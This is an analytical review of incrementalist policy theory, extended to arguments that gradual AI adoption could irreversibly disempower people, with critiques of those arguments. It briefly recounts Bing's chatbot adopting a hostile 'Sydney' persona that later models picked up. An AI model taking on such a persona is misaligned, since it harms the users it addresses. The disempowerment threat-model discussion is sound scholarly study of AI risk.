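In *Mixed-Scanning*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1967) gave examples of large decisions that are easy to miss in a record of small ones. American defense spending rose from 5 percent of national output when the Korean War began in 1950 to 10.3 percent in 1951. Between 1954 and 1960 it varied only between 9 and 11.3 percent. Someone who studied only those later years would see a clear case of incrementalism, but the small adjustments were all made within one very large decision. Etzioni made a similar argument about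 the American space agency. Its first budget was fairly small and increased for years afterward, but when Congress created the agency in 1958, it must have known from experience that such commitments are hard to reverse.

Small steps also need an outside standard to judge them by. Incrementalists say that an official can reverse a step that led in the wrong direction, but the official can't recognize such a step without some idea of where the policy should go. Without that idea, small changes may go round in circles. The economist Kenneth Boulding joked that people who followed the method would stagger through history like drunks. Etzioni added that when policy emerges from bargaining, it mostly reflects the interests of the most powerful, and people who are poor or unorganized get too little.

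Etzioni's own method was mixed scanning. His later encyclopedia entry, *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations* (2016), defines it as a hierarchy in which lower-order, incremental decisions work out the fundamental ones or prepare for them. The 1967 article explains it with weather satellites. A complete survey would photograph the whole sky in detail as often as possible, producing more pictures than anyone could analyze. An incrementalist would watch the places where storms had recently formed and some of the area around them, and miss a hurricane that formed elsewhere. Etzioni would use one wide-angle camera to cover the whole sky in little detail and another to zoom in on anything in the wide view worth examining.

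Under this method, officials should use the wide-angle camera more at regular intervals, such as at the annual budget, and also when their surroundings have changed a lot or a run of small steps has brought no improvement. A wider view can also give them a reason to continue when short-term results look bad. Doctors sometimes let a patient's fever rise because it speeds recovery, but someone who judged only by the next temperature reading would stop them.

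This seems a real improvement on Lindblom's version, and it takes little time. A government can muddle through eleven months of the year and spend the twelfth reviewing its direction. But Etzioni admitted that a broad review misses trouble that shows up only in detail. His method also relies on people recognizing a fundamental decision when they make one. The space agency's first budget was modest, and Etzioni thought that small decisions often prepare the way for large ones. Officials may not realize that a decision was fundamental until it has become difficult to change.

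### Late effects, thresholds and the need for theory

In *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All*, Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner (1979) asked why small steps are supposed to be good. They found that defenders of small steps mix up several justifications, and they critiqued each one separately. They doubted that many people would defend any of these justifications in its pure form, but thought that elements of each had caused real failures.

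Goodin and Waldner argued that officials need some theory even if they take small steps, doing more of what they try if they like the results and trying something else if they don't. Without a theory, they can't tell which steps are small. Nobody would call one little bomb on the suburbs of Leningrad an incremental change in foreign policy, but only because everybody has a theory about how the Soviet government would react. They also can't tell how long to wait for results. Regulators allowed thalidomide and the synthetic estrogen DES into general use because neither did any evident harm to the people who took them. But thalidomide caused birth deformities in their children, and DES caused vaginal cancer in their daughters.

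Goodin and Waldner considered an extreme case of this, a policy whose benefits are immediate and whose harms take a hundred years to appear. Officials who respond only to results would expand it for a century, because every step would look like a success. Even if they stopped it on the day the first harm appeared, people would suffer for another hundred years from the ever larger doses already given.

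Giving up on a policy too soon can also do damage. British governments tried one remedy after another for a declining economy, and dropped each when it didn't quickly produce a clear success. Goodin and Waldner cited economists who believed that any of several remedies could have worked with more time. Braybrooke objected that incrementalists had claimed only that their strategy was the best available, not that it was free of error. Goodin and Waldner answered that the governments could have used a theory of how long to wait. That is true, but by their own account British ministers had too many economic theories, held by advisers who disagreed profoundly, so telling them to use theory is less helpful if they couldn't tell which one was right.

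Thresholds are another reason why a good record can mislead. The atmosphere can clear itself of only a limited amount of sulfur pollution. White families in an American city might stay as the number of Black families in the neighborhood slowly rose, then leave in large numbers once it passed some critical point. Up to the threshold, every small step has a small effect, and the person taking the steps becomes more confident each time. Lindblom's official learns from the results of similar steps, but the step that crosses a threshold has a different effect even though it is otherwise like the earlier ones.

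Delay isn't a complete answer, because people also suffer when a useful medicine is late. Goodin and Waldner preferred to look for evidence about how the harm might occur. In 1976, for example, the US transportation secretary, William Coleman, allowed the supersonic airliner Concorde a 16-month trial and planned to judge its noise by the results. But the effects of aircraft noise on people build up over time, so the trial could have ended before they appeared. Instead of waiting, the government could have studied existing evidence from aviation workers and people who lived near airports.

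### Small steps as experiments

A more careful incrementalist has a theory and uses small steps to test it. Officials who change one thing at a time should be able to see the effect of each change. Goodin and Waldner thought this a much better argument, though it works only if other conditions stay reasonably stable.

It is often hard to tell what effect a policy has had. Connecticut cracked down on speeding in 1955, and a year later road deaths were 12 percent lower. The governor, Abraham Ribicoff, credited the crackdown. Two researchers, Campbell and Ross, then looked at more years of data and found that deaths had varied so much before 1955 that the drop might have been another fluctuation. In New Jersey, the state drastically changed its welfare laws while economists were testing a negative income tax, which pays money to people with low earnings. The economists knew the change would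 distort their results but had no easy way to correct for it.

Repeating an experiment in many places evens out accidental differences between them, but doesn't help if the same outside event affects them all. A job-training program for young people may look useless in every city during a national recession. Britain's Labour government of 1945 faced this problem on a large scale. Goodin and Waldner thought the government was right not to wait for pilot projects, because demobilization and economic upheaval would have hidden anything the pilots could have shown. It could only plan as well as possible with the knowledge it had.

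If people and circumstances change while an experiment is running, officials may also get a correct answer that no longer applies. This connects the need for theory with Dror's objection. He worried that old experience would be a poor guide to a new situation, and Goodin and Waldner showed that the results of last year's experiment can go out of date too.

### Small is not the same as reversible

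Officials might also prefer small steps because they expect to be able to undo them. Goodin and Waldner accepted that irreversible effects usually require large changes, but found the link between size and reversibility too loose to rely on. Whalers can catch blue whales for years without permanent damage, as long as they leave enough to breed. Once the catch passes that limit, the species may die out. A fleet that added one ship a year would cross the limit with a step no bigger than the earlier ones.

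The amount of nuclear waste hardly affects how easily it can be recovered, but the storage method does. Waste is easier to recover from a salt-lined store than from deep under polar ice or the bottom of the ocean. If 500 cubic feet is put into the ocean a little at a time, it is no easier to recover than 1,000 cubic feet dumped at once. An official who wants to be able to undo a decision should therefore consider the storage method, and can't rely on going slowly.

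Irreversibility is a reason for caution when people are unsure of a change's effects, but it can be an advantage when they understand the effects well and want them. Smallpox vaccination, for example, was more attractive because immunity to the disease is hard to lose.

Policymakers can also wait before taking a step. Some knowledge comes only from trying a policy, but some comes with time, as when researchers find a better option or a way to undo something that used to be permanent. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. When the useful knowledge will come anyway, taking a small irreversible step gives up option value and adds little knowledge. Goodin and Waldner concluded that no general class of situations calls only for small changes. Whether to keep changes small depends on what people know about the particular system they are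 interfering with. Their examples support this conclusion well.

### Who gets to object

In 1980, Ian Lustick set out four propositions about what makes disjointed incrementalism more or less useful. *Assessing incrementalism* cites his argument that incrementalism is less likely when one set of actors has disproportionate control over decisions. Lindblom's watchdogs can protect neglected interests only if officials have to listen to them, so an organization dominated by one group may take small steps and still have nobody to tell it when those steps are going wrong.

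In 1992, Andrew Weiss and Edward Woodhouse defended incrementalism against four common complaints: that it has no goals, is conservative, applies only in a narrow range of cases, and is hostile to analysis. They also complained that policy scholars had never tried in a sustained way to explain how practitioners could get better at incrementalism, a fair criticism of both sides after thirty years of argument. Atkinson (2011), in *Lindblom's lament*, points out that Lindblom grew increasingly unhappy with the quality of public inquiry but did not blame incrementalism.

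The defense of incrementalism works best against the charge of conservatism. Small steps can add up to large changes, and officials who want to change nothing don't need a theory to do so. The complaint about range is harder to dismiss, because Dror's conditions and Goodin and Waldner's thresholds describe situations in which even a skilled and ambitious incrementalist would go wrong. Weiss and Woodhouse wanted scholars to study how people can act fairly intelligently when they rarely understand complex problems. That is a better question than whether incrementalism is good, and the answer doesn't always have to be a small step.

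### Path dependence

Robert Dahl and Lindblom listed the ease of reversing small steps among the advantages of incrementalism in 1953, six years before Lindblom's article on muddling through. Leslie Pal's *Assessing incrementalism* tests five of the theory's basic assumptions against later research and finds three weak, including the assumption that officials can reverse and remedy their decisions.

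Path dependence, in which earlier choices narrow later ones, can make even small steps hard to reverse. Lindblom gave the example of a traffic engineer who deals with congestion by making streets one-way, a few at a time. Turning a sign around is easy, but by the time someone wants to do it, shops, bus routes and parking may have adapted to the new traffic, and the people who gain from it will defend it. Pal notes that even small decisions acquire passionate supporters, so anyone who wants to reverse a decision has to deal with the supporters too.

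Political scientists often explain path dependence by increasing returns, a process in which each step in one direction makes the next more attractive compared with the alternatives. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, argues that such processes can give small or chance events large consequences and make some courses of action almost impossible to reverse once begun. The order of events then matters as well as their size. A correction that is easy in the second year may no longer be feasible in the tenth, even if nobody has taken an unusually large step in between.

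Pal sees a possible contradiction between incrementalists' claims that small steps are easy to undo and that they can add up to a major change. Each claim may be true of some steps, but the more the steps build on one another, the harder it becomes to undo even one. As a rough illustration, suppose every step depends on all the steps before it. Three steps then have three links between them, while ten have 45 (10 × 9 ÷ 2). Removing the first of the ten means rearranging the nine others, even though the steps are no larger.

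Real policies are seldom that tightly connected, and governments sometimes overcome path dependence. Difficulty in reversing a policy is also not always a bad sign. People may have organized their lives around the policy because it is good for them, in which case they would be right to resist its removal. But path dependence does mean that a small step's reversibility can't be treated as fixed.

### Conditions that evidence can test

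Taken together, these arguments suggest some conditions that can be checked against experience.

| Condition for relying on small steps | What would show that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Present results are tolerable | The people affected reject them, and small changes can't improve them fast enough |
| The problem and the means stay similar | The results of earlier steps no longer predict the results of new ones |
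| Effects appear before many more steps follow | Serious harm comes to light only after several further steps |
| People can trace effects to causes | Other changes in the same period explain the results equally well |
| No threshold is close | One more small step has a sudden, large effect |
| Outsiders can object effectively | One group controls both the decisions and the information about them |
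| Going back stays affordable | The cost of reversal keeps rising until nobody able to pay it is willing to |

Dror insisted that his conditions had to hold together, but the later arguments suggest that strength in one area can often make up for weakness in another. Officials who lack relevant experience can still manage if new results arrive quickly. Late results are tolerable if the change remains easy to reverse, and a permanent step may be fine if people understand its effects well in advance, as they did with smallpox vaccination. The most dangerous combination is when effects appear late and the change gets harder to reverse over time, because nobody has seen a reason to reverse it while doing so is still easy.

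## The argument that small AI steps add up to an irreversible change

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could bring about this dangerous combination across a whole society, through a process called gradual disempowerment. In their view, governments, markets and cultures look after people partly because they need people to run, and AI is gradually removing that need. People then lose influence over one institution after another, and each loss makes the next more likely, until nobody who wants to go back has the power to do so. This is an argument about what could happen, and some of its premises have much more evidence than others.

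### Why institutions look after people

The argument starts from the claim that the economy, the state and culture mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People bring this about deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also do it without trying. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and the buyer has the money because somebody else needs their work. Payment for labor has stayed at about 60 percent of American national income for more than a century.

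Governments need people too, to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. The best evidence that this matters comes from rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these governments can act more independently of their citizens, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Norway is one exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one for more than half a century since, so institutions built while a government still needs its people can sometimes survive after it stops needing them.

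Pensioners also fit the argument poorly. They mostly don't work or fight, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet governments treat them fairly well because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that politicians respect votes only because ignoring them would lead to strikes, unrest and perhaps mutiny. That is plausible but hard to test, since there has never been a country where people kept the vote after the state stopped needing them for anything else.

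Kulveit and colleagues may also overestimate how much being needed protects people today. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organized interests, the citizens generally lost. Other political scientists dispute the result. If it is right, people have less protection to lose. But relying on small steps would also be riskier, because the public that is supposed to notice mistakes and demand corrections would be weak from the start.

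### Removing the need for people

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI can increasingly do both. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies towards AI. They also point out that a company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a new employee needs years of training. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety and minimum-wage rules for people, but face few equivalent costs for AI.

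The expectation that AI will soon do a job can make it harder for an office to go without AI, even if the office has not started using it. A student who expects this has less reason to train for the job, and an employer has less reason to pay for the training. The supply of skilled people can therefore shrink before AI is able to replace them, which makes AI more necessary.

Early results can also mislead. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple projection, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over every task within a fixed time. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The projection assumes full automation, so it can't show that this will happen. But it shows that wages could rise for several years and still collapse later, which is a problem for anyone who chooses each step by looking at the results of the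 last one.

In the milder of their two outcomes, people get richer in absolute terms but make a share of economic decisions that shrinks towards nothing. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. An official who watched only incomes and growth would see no reason to object to the milder outcome, and might not notice it turning into the worse one.

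The argument about culture is that AI could remove a limit on how harmful ideas can get. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with those communities. AI systems that write, recommend and respond to one another's work could keep such a belief going without healthy human communities. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which could easily adopt the same persona. This is rather weak evidence, because Sydney spread mainly through people who found it entertaining.

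For the state, the most serious change would be in the police and the army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government has to be careful about harming the families they come from. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would remove much of that restraint, and might let a government stop a protest before it grew. AI could also draft and interpret laws until citizens could no longer understand them without AI help. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that officials are so replaceable. They argue that even artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at nearly all mental work, doesn't promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy." If they are right, a state could delegate a great deal to AI and still depend on people.

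AI's growing abilities make it possible to replace workers in many jobs, but the argument also depends on how far institutions go in replacing them. A company that needs half as many workers still needs the other half, who may gain bargaining power if their work becomes a bottleneck. Kulveit and colleagues describe strong incentives to keep replacing people, but they don't estimate how far or how fast institutions will go.

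### How losses could spread and become permanent

Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on one institution to correct another, as many people first suggest, can move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. They agree that this would help with poverty, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them for money. Similarly, a government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI content would also have power over what they see and hear.

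Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape public opinion and policy. Kulveit and colleagues take this as a warning that the links between the economy, culture and the state don't automatically protect people. But researchers, campaigners and courts eventually helped bring in higher taxes and advertising bans, and smoking fell a long way in many countries, though only after millions of deaths. The same links can spread harm or help correct it, and the paper doesn't establish which will happen faster when AI is involved.

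The claim of irreversibility has the least evidence behind it. Kulveit and colleagues explain that the change could become locked in because people who no longer supply labor, taxes or soldiers have nothing to withhold when they want something changed. But they leave the location of the tipping points as an open research question, and they think people can still intervene now. They also expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, since the more money a limit costs companies and countries, the more they gain by getting around it.

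### When every step passes and the sequence fails

This argument is a harder test of Lindblom's method than a bad forecast would be, because people could follow the method faithfully and still reach an outcome none of them would have chosen. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this could happen.

Suppose each new use of AI brings a benefit of 1 to the organization that adopts it. The uses also make one another more harmful, so that *k* of them together do total harm of *k*² ÷ 10. The harm added by step *k* is then

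(2*k* − 1) ÷ 10.

Someone who counted all the harm would stop after the fifth step, because the sixth adds 1.1 in harm and only 1 in benefit. But if each organization bears only a tenth of the harm it adds, the benefit of every step up to the fiftieth exceeds the harm that the organization taking it bears. By then the benefits total 50 and the harm totals 250.

The harm comes from the fifty steps together, so examining each step in isolation would not identify any of them as the mistake. The first would have done harm of only 0.1 by itself, and the fiftieth is harmful mainly because of the forty-nine before it.

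Economists know well that decisions can neglect the harm they do, and so did Lindblom. He relied on partisan mutual adjustment, in which the people harmed object and force a change. That works only while they have some leverage. A union can threaten to strike because the employer needs its members, and taxpayers have influence because the government needs their money. If the steps that do the harm also take away this leverage, muddling through fails and so does its means of correction. Dror asked whether experience would still be a good guide, but here people might understand exactly what was going wrong and still be unable to force a change.

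The loss of leverage may be hard to see. A union that hasn't called a strike for ten years doesn't know whether a strike would still work. It finds out when it calls one, and by then the employer may have had years to prepare.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) uses climate change to explain how AI could cause a catastrophe without any single disastrous event. Each emission is minor, but together emissions can change the climate irreversibly. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative hypothesis" is that many smaller AI-related disruptions could weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, the economy might keep growing and elections might still take place.

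Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has ruined public debate, and hackers can get into vital systems through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what to do, and regional conflicts turn into wars. Society might have coped with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

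The earlier stages of this process could look like successful muddling through. Kasirzadeh expects partial recoveries even as the overall system becomes more fragile. After each recovery, officials could reasonably say they had found a problem and fixed it. To detect the growing fragility, they would need to measure how much slack was left in the system, which is much harder than checking whether the latest crisis is over.

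The scenario is a thought experiment with no probability attached. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread quickly, but not that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

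### A model with no way back

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives a reason why officials might not check how the small steps add up. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slow, structural dangers. Sahoo expects this habit to get worse with AI systems that select information for its power to hold attention. Officials would hurry from one crisis to the next, human deliberation would seem too slow, and they would leave more decisions to AI. Someone could sensibly defend each step, but with less practice officials would become less able to question AI's decisions, which would be a reason to delegate even more.

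Sahoo turns this into an equation for an institution's capacity to challenge or change what AI recommends:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − δ × share of decisions delegated − α if the capacity goes unused).

In the main version, δ is 0.08 and α is 0.09, so if AI makes all the decisions and people get no practice, capacity falls by 17 percent a year. After 15 years, about 6 percent is left. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years in this version, 8 to 12 years if capacity decays faster, and 40 to 50 if it decays more slowly. Sahoo considers the result robust because only the date changes across these versions.

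But this result follows from how the equation is set up. Capacity can fall or stay the same but cannot rise, even through hiring or training. Sahoo argues that institutions would have no incentive to rebuild beyond a certain point, yet accepts that they could do so earlier, which the equation also leaves out. If an institution restored a tenth of its missing capacity each year, its capacity would settle at about 37 percent of the original level (0.10 ÷ 0.27) instead of falling towards zero, even with complete delegation and no practice. That may or may not be enough.

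The data are weak too. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. This fits the idea that emergencies crowd out long-term work. However, Sahoo also says that prevention fell from about 86 to 52 percent of all federal spending, which can't be right for a government that spent well over $2 trillion in 2007. Sahoo also claims that unused mental skills decay by 10 to 20 percent a month, but one of the sources cited for this is a paper called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. The model helps show what an irreversible process would require, but its dates don't deserve much weight.

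### Would people let it happen?

The Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds it implausible that people would slide into disaster without much resistance. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, people have gone on hunger strike against advanced AI, and Hollywood writers struck for limits on its use in 2023. AI also threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the machine-breakers were.

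People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Expectations about AI could have the opposite effect, with fear of losing control leading to political action that prevents the loss. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which the expected arrival of extremely powerful AI causes enough upheaval to redirect AI development, possibly before the technology exists. This matters for small steps because people could react before the harm occurs, which would shorten the feedback delay.

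Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers, China's ruling party can control how companies use AI, and the United States has mostly let companies decide for themselves. If one approach went badly, people could compare it with the others and perhaps move to a country that had chosen differently. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that countries compete, so a cautious country could keep its people in charge and still lose power to countries that delegated more to AI. That risk depends on how much economic and military advantage delegation would bring.

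The criticism of one-sided feedback seems fair, but resistance is not the same as correction. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers had more success because the studios still needed them. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while people still have something to withhold, although the harm is hardest to prove then. Jedlička also concedes that some harms become clear only once a technology is entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels, that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power, and that societies that escaped earlier technological traps may have been lucky. Events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt.

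The economist Tyler Cowen raises different doubts in *Gradual Empowerment?*, a 2025 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He calls the paper one of the smarter arguments of its kind but asks when humans were ever in control. He expects many competing AI systems, with plenty of human owners, because people can already copy good models cheaply. An individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, but societies hardly ever unite this way. Cowen sees no reason to think that AI systems in China and America would conspire against humans, and considers "checks and balances forever" much more likely.

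Cowen's point about individuals is good because it shows that people can be safe without being powerful. The demand for a model of AI collusion is less convincing, since Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has to conspire. The number of horses fell sharply once farmers had tractors, without anyone conspiring against them. But people, unlike horses, can own assets, and widespread ownership of AI could protect them if they could keep it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they could, and cite England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, that was a transfer between groups of people, and the aristocrats' descendants didn't starve.

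### Slow change and resilience

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more optimistic account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took a long time to transform society. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies build useful products with it, and then people and organizations adopt those products and change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the largest effects to take decades. In a later guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

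Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. This would keep institutions dependent on people, a dependence that Kulveit and colleagues think will end. But how much power people keep depends on how much control these jobs give them. A person who can investigate a recommendation and reject it still has leverage, while someone with the same job title who approves two hundred a day without time to read them has very little.

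Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They think drastic measures designed for superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, by aggravating problems such as inequality. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they accept that precaution is sometimes justified. But they want stronger reasons for restricting an activity before it has done demonstrable harm, especially when resilience is a workable alternative.

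This burden of proof would be sensible if harm appeared promptly and people could repair it. It is harder to defend if the evidence appears only after people have lost the power to respond. Resilience helps here only if it includes the ability to take decisions back from AI. A hospital or power company can be very good at surviving accidents while becoming steadily more dependent on AI.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take AI's transformative potential seriously and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will determine how fast the transformation happens. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials take years. They criticize both people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who defend every obstacle to keep things as they are. They would rather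 ask how to test drugs faster without losing the protection that trials provide. They want serious institutional reform but value institutions as a source of stability, and they call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks.

If slow institutions give society time to adapt, making them faster could reduce that time. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that reformed institutions might also notice and correct mistakes faster, so the effect would depend on whether change or correction speeds up more. They do accept that slowing change can give society valuable time, as long as preserving the status quo doesn't become a goal in itself.

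Critics have disputed the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will be able to do everything a person can do, but better. That is too simple, because a country with such an AI could still reserve some decisions for people, and even an AI with large gaps in its abilities could take over enough work to weaken most people's bargaining power. But theahura is right that each gap AI closes removes a reason to need people.

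Slow adoption only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capabilities. If AI takes forty years to spread, people have longer to notice what is happening, but also longer to lose their skills and get used to the change.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about three things that people could measure, at least roughly. One is how quickly organizations delegate decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push organizations to delegate more and more, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the difficulty of changing an organization to slow this down. To settle this, someone would have to count the decisions that people no longer make, or make only formally.

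Another disagreement is about the speed of response. Jedlička expects people to react early, in some cases before the harm occurs, and Kapoor and colleagues think institutions can reform themselves. Sahoo expects institutions to get worse at responding as they delegate more. Whether institutional response times are falling would be better evidence of who is right than protest alone, because a petition that changes nothing doesn't bring a correction sooner.

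The two sides also disagree about whether the changes can be reversed. Organizations that try to take work back from AI might be able to rehire and retrain people within a few months, or they might find that the skills, the staff and the will to pay for them are gone. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that AI's effects will take decades, and Kulveit and colleagues could still be right that they will leave humans disempowered, if what people give up in that time is hard to get back.

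## Models and laboratory experiments on small steps with late feedback

In a formal model, researchers can change the speed of AI adoption and hold everything else constant, which they can't do with a real country. In a laboratory, they can do much the same with real people. These methods are useful for finding out which facts would make small steps a good or bad strategy, but they can't settle how risky AI delegation is, because the results depend on what the researchers assume and whom they recruit.

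### Bendor's model

Bendor (1995), in *A Model of Muddling Through*, put Lindblom's advice into mathematical form after decades of inconclusive argument, to check which of Lindblom's claims follow from his assumptions. In each period, officials with limited powers of reasoning choose between the current policy and one alternative, which comes from outside the model. Bendor used the model to test Lindblom's claims that it helps to attack the same problem repeatedly, to have several decision makers work on it, and to search close to the present policy.

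Repeated attempts and extra decision makers help when policy areas don't conflict or conflict only in certain ways, but not under other realistic kinds of conflict.

A crude example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose two agencies have overlapping work, and each step one of them takes improves its own results by 2 and worsens the other's by 3. After ten steps each, both are 10 worse off than when they started, even though each step helped the agency that took it. Further steps deepen the loss. Extra decision makers don't help if they all work for the same agency, because they only get better at spotting what helps that agency. An unemployment office could cause this kind of problem by using AI to decide claims faster and leaving another office to handle the appeals.

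Lindblom would have expected the injured agency to complain and bargain. If it can, the damage may stop after a step or two. So the value of trying repeatedly depends partly on Lustick's condition that no single group controls the decisions.

Lindblom's best-known claim did worse. Bendor found that the advantage of searching near the present policy disappears in many plausible settings. Officials may well judge a familiar option more accurately, but they also have less to gain from it. Suppose a nearby option is equally likely to improve matters by 1 or worsen them by 1, and officials judge it correctly nine times out of ten. If they adopt it whenever it looks good, their average gain is

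½ × 0.9 × 1 − ½ × 0.1 × 1 = 0.4.

A distant option could improve or worsen matters by 10, and officials judge it correctly only six times out of ten. Their average gain is then

½ × 0.6 × 10 − ½ × 0.4 × 10 = 1.

Officials make four times as many mistakes with the distant option and still do better by considering it. But if its bad outcome were a loss of 20, they would lose 1 on average and should keep to the nearby options. In this example, which again uses invented numbers, the case for small steps depends more on how bad the worst mistake could be than on how well officials understand the nearby options.

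### Bold experiments and policies that get stuck

In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve began to steer the economy by targeting growth in the money supply, and it abandoned the approach three years later. The results were mixed, but the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that the episode was very informative because it was so radical. Callander (2008) uses the episode in *Searching for Good Policies* to introduce a model of when voters should experiment boldly.

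In this model, voters know roughly how a change in policy will move the outcome, but the actual relationship between policies and outcomes is jagged, so a change can overshoot or backfire. They learn the exact result of each policy they try. The further an untried policy is from any whose result they know, the less certain they are about it. At each election they pick the policy whose immediate result they expect to like best.

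Callander's equations imply a simple rule for the first election. Voters try something new only if the present outcome differs from the one they want by more than

unpredictability ÷ (2 × average effect),

where both quantities are measured per unit of policy change. If the average effect is 1 and the unpredictability is 4, voters put up with an outcome that is off by 2. If it is off by 10, they move policy by 8 units at once. With an unpredictability of 10, they would move it by only 5. Dror was therefore right that bad results justify a large step, and Lindblom was right that uncertainty is a reason to take a smaller one.

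Callander finds that early policy experiments are often bold and all go in the same direction. Later ones are smaller, because voters are then choosing policies that lie between two they have already tried. Knowing the outcomes on both sides makes these policies safer to try. A policy halfway between two known ones 10 units apart has half the uncertainty of a policy 5 units beyond the last one tried.

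But voters can also stop searching while the outcome is still very bad, because every untried policy looks riskier than the bad one they know. This can happen without lobbying or any cost of switching. It depends partly on the assumption that voters care only about the present, and so have no reason to try a policy just to learn from it. The published version, Callander (2011), adds that policy can improve over time if candidates are unsure what voters want.

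Political conflict gives governments another reason to take small steps, one that has little to do with learning. Kawai and Li (2014), in *The Politics of Kludges*, model incremental fixes that leave a policy's basic faults in place and make it needlessly complicated. Opposing parties choose such fixes more often when the system makes it hard to pass anything else, and sometimes add them to obstruct each other. An outsider who saw only a long series of small changes might mistake them for careful learning from experience.

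One simulation, in Chanda and Yayavaram's *An Algorithm to find Superior Fitness on NK Landscapes under High Complexity* (2020), is much more favorable to Lindblom. It represents a policy as 20 yes-or-no choices, which gives just over a million combinations. How well each choice works depends on several of the others. The "muddling through" algorithm divides the choices into four clusters and changes one choice at random. It keeps the change if the other choices in that cluster do better, even if the policy as a whole gets worse.

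Across 10,000 randomly generated problems, with up to 1,000 steps each, this algorithm beat three rival methods when each choice depended on at least eight others. On simpler problems it was inefficient and sometimes found worse solutions. The rivals accept only changes that improve the whole policy, so they get stuck when any one change would make it worse. The muddling algorithm can pass through bad combinations to reach a good one.

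This supports letting different groups pursue their own interests more than it supports small steps. Chanda and Yayavaram got even better results by allowing two changes per move instead of one. Their algorithm also scores every trial immediately and, at the end, selects the best combination it found. A government that copied it would have to put real people through the bad combinations, perhaps for years, and then be able to return to the best one.

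### The time available before a threshold

None of these models has a deadline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI makes 2 percent of the decisions in some field and that the change becomes irreversible at 40 percent. If AI's share keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time available is

doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ starting share).

The share has to double about 4.3 times to grow from 2 to 40 percent. If it doubles every 9 months, this takes 39 months, and institutions that need 36 months to notice the problem and put a correction into force would be just in time. If it doubles every 6 months, this takes 26 months, and the same correction comes ten months too late.

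People might feel safe for most of that time. In the faster case, AI would be making only a tenth of the decisions a year before the change became irreversible.

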